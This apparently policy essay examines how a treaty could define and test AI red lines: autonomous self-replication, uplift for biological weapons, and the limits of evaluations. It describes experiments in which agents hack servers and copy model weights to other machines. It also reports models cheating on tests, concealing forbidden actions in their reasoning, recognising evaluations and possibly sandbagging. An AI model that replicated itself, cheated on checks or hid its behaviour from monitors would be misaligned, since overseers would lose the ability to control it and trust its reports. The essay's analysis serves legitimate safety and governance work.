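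OpenAI and Google had given their own, more capable models the lowest risk rating for replication. Like AISI, they had tested their models on component tasks. Pan and colleagues argued that their own test was in one way harder, because the copy had to be able to copy itself again, whereas the companies' tasks included just installing a different, openly available model. They also complained that the companies had not published enough about their scaffolding for anyone to repeat the tests. Both points are fair, but the Fudan agents never had to steal weights, earn money or hide.

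The Fudan group ran a short chain of steps from start to finish on a prepared machine, while AISI tested parts of a much longer chain one at a time, with some realistic obstacles. Neither observed a system escape. The two results are consistent, and a government would learn from them that copying was easy by 2024 but escaping was still hard.

### From single steps to the whole chain

AI models have improved quickly on tests of the component skills needed for autonomous replication. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two frontier models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI cautioned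 that the tests are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected.

If replication takes five independent steps and a system passes each one 60 per cent of the time, it completes all five in one attempt with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8 per cent. Under a treaty that sets the red line at a 50 per cent success rate, the system has crossed the line if the threshold applies to each step, but not if it applies to the whole sequence.

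| What the treaty counts | Result for this system | Verdict at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Passing at least one of the five steps | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% | Crossed |
| Passing every step when testers set each one separately | 60% on each | Crossed |
| Completing all five in a single attempt | 0.6⁵ = 7.8% | Not crossed |
| Completing all five at least once in 10 attempts | 1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)¹⁰ = 55% | Crossed |
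| Completing all five at least once in 100 attempts | Over 99.9% | Crossed |

The system is the same in every row. The single-attempt rule is appropriate if any failure gets the system caught. If the system can fail unnoticed and start again, the rules that allow many attempts give a better estimate of the risk. If it can try each step up to ten times before moving on, it completes the chain more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The amount of monitoring on the machines therefore affects the risk as much as the system's skill does.

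A single copy is also less worrying than a population that keeps growing. If each attempt has a 7.8 per cent chance of success, a copy that makes 13 attempts before someone stops it will leave one successor on average. With more attempts than that, the copies multiply faster than people remove them.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If the system passes or fails all five steps together, it completes the chain 60 per cent of the time. If its failures are spread across the runs, it might never complete the chain, because five steps that each fail 40 per cent of the time are enough to put at least one failure in every run. Testing the steps separately cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to test the whole chain.

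### Whole-chain tests in 2026

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, did this for one version of the chain. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately weak server and leave a working copy of a model running on it. Leaving out runs in which the agent refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, succeeded in 6 of 37, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 29 of 36. Two earlier versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, succeeded in 12 of 36.

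Air and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights across in only 8, started them running in 4 and had a responding copy in 2. Across the eight steps tracked, its average pass rate on reaching a step was 78 per cent, yet it finished the chain only 6 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, which was already easy, but it was better at finishing the chain. A treaty that averaged scores across the steps would have rated Opus 4 as dangerous already, and could have missed how quickly Opus 4.6 improved on the steps where Opus 4 was weak.

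The success rate also depends on which runs are counted. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33 to 15 per cent. An inspector who wants to know what a system can do should exclude refusals, particularly as Air and colleagues found them inconsistent, and fine-tuning can remove them from a model whose weights are public. There is some reason to count them when judging a product as people will use it.

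Air and colleagues gave the Claude and GPT agents the weights of an open Qwen model to install in place of their own, which sit on their developers' servers. The result shows that these agents can carry out the operation, but it is little evidence of whether they could first get their own weights off those servers. The open models copied their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, and in a separate demonstration it spread from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction.

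These experiments were still much easier than an escape. Each server had one simple weakness, no defences and chips able to run the model, and the agents knew its address. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle.

The next dispute was again about what counts as a copy. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned that small models might within months be able to spread across cheap devices such as smart ovens. In four out of five trials, an open model called GLM-5.2 set up a working model on each of eight simulated Android devices. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was far too large for the devices,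 and it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them. The devices also had an entry point that required no login, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that this made the result an upper bound on real-world success.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment showed no self-replication and no hacking (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). He is right about the replication by the Fudan group's definition, which requires a copy with the same functions as the original. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion weights or fewer could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when joining them. The warning is based on their forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

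### What a treaty would have to specify

A red line that an inspector could apply would be much longer than the Beijing scientists' sentence. It might prohibit releasing any AI system that, at least once in 100 attempts, sets up a working copy of its own model on a computer that nobody has prepared for it. Testers would give the system ordinary software tools and internet access, remove its refusals, and provide no help after the first instruction.

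The words "its own model" would exempt Opus 4.6 installing Qwen and GLM-5.2 installing Llama. That exemption may be too broad, since a system that spreads another capable model could do as much harm. A treaty could count installing a model of similar ability as copying, as the Beijing statement does for building one, but its parties would then need a way to compare the models' abilities.

The draft's words "nobody has prepared" would exempt the Fudan agents. Without them, models that anyone could download in 2024 would be in breach, and no government could recall every copy. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark, counts copying to the same machine and copying to another machine as different levels of self-replication. States could ignore the lower levels and prohibit the higher ones. The draft would also have to specify what protects the weights, whether the system must pay for its computers, and who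 monitors those computers, because these obstacles account for much of the difference between replicating in a test and escaping in practice.

The phrase "after the first instruction" makes this a rule about ability. Some researchers define self-replication differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts an agent as replicating only if nobody asked it to. The experimenters gave agents real work on a cluster of servers, such as coping with heavy demand, and watched whether they would copy themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports a similar experiment on more than 20 agents, and according to Air and colleagues, over half of the models tried to copy themselves. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. The setting may explain much of the disagreement, because engineers normally handle heavy demand on a service by running extra copies,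 so an agent that does this may only be carrying out its task. A ban on unprompted copying would therefore have to specify which copies an operator has already authorised by assigning the task.

The number of attempts is partly a political choice. The system in the worked example would almost certainly cross a line of one success in 100 attempts. A system with a 1 per cent chance per attempt would cross it 63 per cent of the time, so two honest laboratories could disagree. The text would have to say whether a success in one laboratory is enough to show that a system has crossed the line, and how realistic the test must be, since testing an escape on the real internet risks causing one. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single cybersecurity challenge. States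 would probably have to agree on a simulation and on what it leaves out.

Governments could not simply adopt the companies' thresholds. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards in its safety policy, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Both companies loosened their rules while test scores were rising.

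High scores on component tests should oblige a developer to run a whole-chain test, and success on that test, over many attempts, should block release. Banning any system that can complete a single step would outlaw useful products, because customers want agents that can rent a server and install software on it. A ban that applies only to the whole chain targets the danger but may leave little time to prepare, since Claude's score on Palisade's version of the test rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. The whole-chain tests so far have come from a university, a non-profit group and an AI company, so governments could adopt this rule without first building their own laboratory, provided they agreed on the wording and had someone competent to check the results.

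## Measuring help with biological and chemical weapons

A tester can measure replication by giving an AI system an instruction and watching what it does. Uplift also depends on the person who receives the help, so researchers give two similar groups the same task, let only one group use AI, and compare how many people in each group succeed.

The usual measure of uplift is a ratio. If 6 per cent of people succeed without AI and 9 per cent succeed with it, the uplift is 9/6, or 1.5. A ratio alone would make a poor red line because it doesn't show how many more people succeed. Tripling a success rate of 0.1 per cent adds one successful person in every 500, while raising a rate from 40 to 60 per cent adds 100 in every 500 but is only a 1.5-fold increase. A treaty would also need to specify a starting rate, or limit the number of extra people who succeed.

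Drafters would also have to define "without AI". If testers compare each new model with existing free models, each release may add little even as the total help keeps growing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, addresses this in one threshold by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

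### From question sets to the laboratory

Testing what a model knows is much easier than measuring uplift, because nobody has to recruit participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical problems in virology. Testers can rerun a question set on every new model. But experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

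Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. None of the tasks involved laboratory work. Novices who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, with a 95 per cent interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so many participants were not getting the best available help.

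Planning tasks are closer to what an attacker would do. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a non-profit's comparison of seven AI developers, describes a planning trial that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial at the other six developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

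Graders have to judge whether a plan would work without seeing it tried. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests on its Claude Mythos Preview model, shows how hard the resulting scores are to interpret. In a virology planning trial, the average score was 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. People who had Mythos Preview's help still made an average of 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those helped by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. If one critical failure is enough to ruin an attempt, most of these people may have been no closer to succeeding, even though the scores suggest a large gain in ability.

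Only a laboratory trial can show whether people can do the physical work. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a harmless task that needs similar skills and assume those skills carry over. Laboratory trials are also slow and expensive. Before 2026, the few public studies of this kind either had ten or fewer participants or were short.

### The trial by Hong and colleagues

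*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

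The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the three central tasks as their main outcome in advance.

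Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in success.

The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 per cent) and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group completed the step. AI seems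 to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, without helping many more of them finish within eight weeks.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all. The internet group had done slightly better on the three central tasks together, but the model still estimated an uplift of 1.32 for them because it also used results from the other tasks. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

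Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same generation and found a gain about three times as large. They measured accuracy on desk-based work rather than completion of laboratory tasks, so the two figures can both be right. Hong and colleagues found that people often failed to get accurate answers from the models when assembling DNA. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. More practised users might have gained more.

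Other features of the trial could push the result the other way. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire the materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The models were also out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that same month, and it did much better than Opus 4 on Palisade Research's replication test. Models may not have improved as fast at biology as at hacking, but a treaty that required a trial like this before each release would either delay every model for most of a year or assess it after its successors were on sale.

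### How many people a threshold would take

Suppose a treaty prohibited any system with an uplift of 1.5 or more on a typical task. The trial's best estimate, 1.42, is just below that limit, but the interval extends well above and below it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which comes close to reproducing the 85.5 per cent figure, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true uplift exceeds 1.5 and about a 13 per cent chance that it exceeds 2. An inspector could not honestly certify that these models were above or below the 1.5 limit, and would have to accept a one-in-eight risk of error to clear them under a limit of 2.

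A larger trial would narrow the interval, but the size needed depends mostly on how rare success is. Suppose a fraction p₁ of people succeed without AI and p₂ succeed with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (the trial's "power"), with the usual 5 per cent tolerance for false alarms, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. If AI doubles the success rate from 6 to 12 per cent, the bracket is 0.0564 + 0.1056 = 0.162 and the denominator is 0.0036, so n is about 353. That makes 706 people in all, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If each attended all 39 sessions, they would spend about 110,000 hours in the laboratory.

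| Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | About 66 |
| 6% | 12% | 2 | About 353 |
| 6% | 9% | 1.5 | About 1,206 |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | About 2,315 |

The first row shows the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial, which made about 75 people per group seem like enough. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed also overestimated success, predicting 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

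These numbers are for testing whether AI helps at all. Enforcing a red line at an uplift of 2 is harder, because an inspector has to show whether a system's uplift is above or below 2. If the real uplift is 1.4 and 6 per cent of people succeed without AI, showing with the same confidence that the uplift is below 2 would take roughly 1,600 people in each group.

Testers could use fewer participants by choosing easier tasks or by counting the steps people complete, as Hong and colleagues did in their later analysis. With more successes to count, a small trial can detect a difference. But growing healthy cells is far from making a weapon, and a system could improve people's scores on early steps without enabling anyone to finish. The more testers shrink trials in these ways, the more a treaty's parties would have to agree on what the results show about people's ability to make a weapon.

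### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have set their own biological and chemical thresholds without this statistical precision. Anthropic has two, called CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's equivalent is its "High" level, which Fortune (2025) describes as meaningful assistance that enables novices to create known threats.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help enables | What the company does |
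|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and using, known weapons that could cause catastrophe | Filters dangerous requests, controls access and protects the model from theft |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Developing new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists | Extends protections at least as strong to more kinds of use |
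| OpenAI's High | Novices | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Withholds the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks |

None of the thresholds includes a number. Anthropic's CB-1 depends on the word "significantly", and the Beijing scientists' red line depends on "substantially". Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and warns that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

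Both companies have nevertheless acted on their thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional" step (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It did so because it could not rule out that the model gave the level of help in question, according to a summary of the model's *System card*, the document in which a developer reports its tests. Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users and was the first product the company treated as High in biology. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI said that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and that it was being cautious. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the classification required the company to reduce the risks before release.

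Hong and colleagues began testing models, including Opus 4, a few weeks after Anthropic's decision. If Anthropic had waited for a laboratory trial to prove uplift, it would still have had no proof nine months later. Companies can therefore act on a threshold before anyone can measure it precisely, if they treat unresolved doubt as a reason for caution. A government could order the same safeguards for the same reason. This is evidence against the premise that enforcing a limit on a dangerous ability always requires measuring it.

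The companies' task was easier than agreeing a treaty, because a developer loses much less by adding safeguards than by giving up a product, and neither company had to persuade a rival. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model behind both products could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon. It still released Fable 5.1 for general sale with filters and limited Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, to vetted users. Whether Fable 5.1 breaks the Beijing scientists' rule depends on whether drafters count the model's underlying ability or the help an ordinary customer can get from it. If they count ability, Anthropic's own assessment suggests that Fable 5.1 may already break the rule.

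A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, saying that the new version better matched the threat it was worried about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" those trying to develop new weapons, while the new one requires AI to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers but did not cross CB-2. The new definition may well describe the danger better, since a team with money and PhDs could get significant help from many tools. But Anthropic changed the threshold shortly before publishing a result that seems to meet the old definition and not the new one.

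CB-2 is also harder to test than CB-1. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues needs hundreds of ordinary people, but Anthropic estimates that there are only hundreds of relevant world-leading specialists, and no one could recruit enough of them, or enough well-funded teams, for a randomised comparison. Anthropic relies heavily on expert opinion instead. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers on the forum LessWrong agreed, based on the public evidence, that the model was probably below the threshold. They objected that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings.

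### Whether the work needs secret knowledge

The UK government justified AISI partly by claiming that only governments have the secret knowledge needed for national-security evaluations. If so, states need their own testers before they can enforce a red line on weapons. But most of the published evidence on how much AI helps with these weapons comes from people outside government. Hong and colleagues worked mainly at Active Site, a private research organisation, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a grant-maker. They consulted experts on biosecurity and national security about their trial's design and the risks of publishing, but the trial needed ordinary laboratory skills and a harmless virus.

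Private organisations also help to build the developers' tests. According to *SecureBio*, an unofficial summary, SecureBio worked with Deloitte and Signature Science on some of the virology tasks that Anthropic uses. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe moving from tests of what a model knows about biology towards tests of uplift, meaning whether the model expands harmful abilities.

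The British claim is therefore too strong, but partly right. Private testers choose stand-ins and write rubrics based on what they believe makes a weapon hard to build. A government with records of old weapons programmes, or intelligence about current ones, may know that a different step is the real obstacle. If so, a model could score low on every private test and still help someone overcome that obstacle, or score high by helping with easy steps. Governments' secret knowledge is most useful for checking whether the tests measure the right thing, particularly for chemical weapons and new weapons, where private testers have few experts to ask.

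AISI does some of its work in secret. According to The Indian Express, its staff include former members of the intelligence agencies, it works with Britain's national security agencies, and it shares much of its research only with certain government bodies and companies. The newspaper also describes AISI's testers tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making a biological weapon. The exercise showed that the chatbot's safeguards could fail, but it did not measure uplift, because nobody compared what a person could do with and without the instructions.

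Secrecy helps with testing but creates problems for a treaty. A developer cannot design a model to stay below a threshold it is not allowed to see. A foreign government cannot tell whether a secret threshold applies equally to its own companies, or whether whoever set it has changed it. Publishing the threshold in full might be dangerous, because a precise list of the help AI must not give would show an attacker which steps matter most. Anthropic already allows itself to leave information out of its public risk reports if someone could use it to cause harm.

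States could keep the test questions secret and publish the pass mark. For biological and chemical weapons, they might publish the share of novices who complete a harmless series of laboratory tasks with and without AI, the number of participants, and the models available to the control group, so that any competent laboratory could repeat the trial. Each government could privately use its classified knowledge to check whether the harmless tasks were a good guide to the real danger, and ask for different ones without explaining why.

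## What a test result can and cannot prove

A published pass mark settles which result counts, but a success proves more than a failure. If testers get an AI system to copy itself onto a computer that nobody has prepared, the system has the ability. If it fails, they have learned only that it failed with their instructions, tools, time and budget, and someone else might succeed next week. An inspector therefore needs only one genuine success to show a breach, but has only failures to go on when trying to clear a system.

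### How much a failure rules out

Suppose a system tries a replication task ten times and fails every time. A system that succeeds 26 per cent of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one set of ten attempts out of 20, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the testers can therefore rule out only success rates above 26 per cent. After n failures in n attempts, the highest rate they cannot rule out is

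1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system fails all 30 attempts at a task, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is 9.5 per cent. The limit falls to about 3 per cent after 100 failures and about 1 per cent after 300, so testers would need about 300 failures on each version of the task to show that the system succeeds less than once in 100 attempts. These limits assume that the attempts are independent and that the testers are as good as anyone at getting the system to do the task. If all 300 attempts use the same badly worded instruction, the result shows only how rarely the system succeeds with that instruction, and a better one might work more often.

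An inspector also has to consider how likely a crossing was before the test, which statisticians call the prior. Say that 30 per cent of the models reaching the inspector are over the line. The test catches 70 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Test flags the model | Test clears the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the line | 210 | 90 | 300 |
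| Under the line | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 245 | 755 | 1,000 |

A flagged model is over the line 86 per cent of the time (210 of 245). A cleared model is over the line 12 per cent of the time (90 of 755), compared with 30 per cent before testing. The test was therefore worth running, but it clears some dangerous models. To bring the share of cleared models that are over the line below 1 per cent, the test would have to catch about 98 per cent of crossings.

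These numbers depend heavily on how likely the model was to be over the line before the test. If only 5 per cent of models are over the line, a cleared model has a less than 2 per cent chance of being over it, but a flagged model has only a 42 per cent chance. A company that thinks its model is harmless and a critic who thinks it is probably dangerous can therefore reasonably disagree about what the same result means.

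The 70 per cent is also hard to estimate, because testers would need models they already know to be over the line, and for something like escaping human control they may have none. One way round this is an auditing game, in which one team prepares models with a hidden property and another tries to find it. AISI ran one in 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, meaning a model doing worse on a test than it could.

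### Where the errors come from

The most common source of error is weak elicitation, meaning that testers fail to draw out everything a model can do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the institute's elicitation methods: rewording instructions, adjusting a model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards and building software around it. AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

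Results suggest that tests can understate a model's ability. AISI's December 2025 trends report found that better scaffolding consistently raised models' scores on cybersecurity tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. In mid-2026, AISI reported that standard evaluations limit how much computing an agent may use, and that raising the limit changed its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. An agent may therefore fail an inspector's test because the computing budget ran out, then succeed for someone who spends more after release. Refusals can hide just as much. Because of GPT-5.4's refusals in Palisade Research's replication test, an inspector who could test only the public product might have seen less than half of the model's ability.

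A second source of error is that some models can tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its failures may be poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not report how often either occurred. In April 2026 AISI described a test of an openly available agent in a sealed environment, with countermeasures meant to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

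Recognising a test is not the same as deliberately failing it, and neither observation shows that a model did so. But if 40 per cent of the dangerous models that the test would normally catch recognised it and held back, the test would catch 42 per cent of dangerous models instead of 70, and the chance that a cleared model is over the line would rise from 12 to 21 per cent. More attempts would not help, because a model that holds back on the first attempt will probably do so on the three-hundredth.

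Cheating is the third source of error, and it affects successes too. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, the institute defined cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. The label does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI had an automated monitor review runs of its cybersecurity tests, and all five models it examined attempted to cheat in some of them, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

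| Model | Developer | Share of runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. It found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

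A model that cheats on a test can appear to have an ability it lacks, so passing the test proves the ability only if someone has checked how the model passed. AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated the results. Testers cannot rely on asking the models, which described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning was also unreliable. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40 per cent of cases. AISI warns that testers may not have enough time for these checks if companies release models faster.

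Finally, a test may examine the wrong situation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests and counts of how often a model refuses may not show how it behaves in real use. An inspector who asks only once could record a refusal from a model that would answer the same dangerous request after a user rephrased it several times.

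### One model, three scores

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, shows how far a result can depend on the scoring rules. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is not how long the model can keep running. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and it calculated the horizon in three ways.

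| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

A treaty might prohibit releasing models with a time horizon of more than 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's usual method and illegal under the other two, even though all three score the same runs on the same tasks. Each method can be defended. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense for measuring whether a model solved the problem as set, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the problem honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with solving a problem that it avoided. Excluding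 the attempt seems neutral, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about advanced models. To set a common threshold, states would have to agree on the scoring rules as well as the test.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Even the usual method gives an interval that reaches exactly the 40 hours in the example, so an inspector could only just clear the model on that basis. Settling the rules for cheating would not solve the whole problem, because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Once a model completes most of the tasks, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability and cannot show whether it has crossed a red line set higher than that. New tasks that would take a person weeks are slow to write, and someone has to time people doing them. For tasks that are still too hard for models, AISI's 2024 post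 recommends breaking them into stages and giving partial credit, so that testers can see a model approaching a threshold before it gets there.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That is a reasonable way to form a judgement, but it isn't the kind of measurement that the testing-first approach was supposed to supply, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under examination.

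METR also found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR said that a traditional test before release cannot settle whether a model has done so, and that testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

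### Whether anyone can certify a model as safe

AISI said in 2024 that it could not certify models. It wrote in *Early lessons* that it thought the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurances that a particular system was safe. It considered evaluations useful for checking companies' claims, helping developers find weaknesses and keeping governments informed. It also hoped eventually to specify in advance which results would put a model over a threshold. It had begun working on thresholds after governments at the 2024 Seoul summit recognised their significant role in setting them.

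The institute has since moved towards standards, but not as far as certification. In July 2026, the international network of government testing bodies completed its first best-practice guidance, though its members still had open questions about how to evaluate agents (AISI, 2026). On 12 October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026), the institute offered to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". By then it had three years of experience, better tools and more staff, but it also faced the new problem of cheating, which it said could invalidate an evaluation entirely.

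The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how technology affects society, made a broader criticism in 2024. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish whether AI products are safe, for three reasons:

- Developers can game a test by training a model on the questions or by choosing which tests to use.
- Small changes after a test can alter how a model behaves, so the version that officials examined may tell them little about the version on sale.
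- Safety depends on who uses a system, for what and with which tools, so a laboratory test of the model alone covers only part of the problem.

The third point applies most strongly to everyday harms such as bad medical advice, which depend on the product and the patient. It applies less strongly to autonomous replication, where a government mostly wants to know what the model itself can do. The second point applies fully to both, because a few days of extra training can restore an ability that a developer has suppressed.

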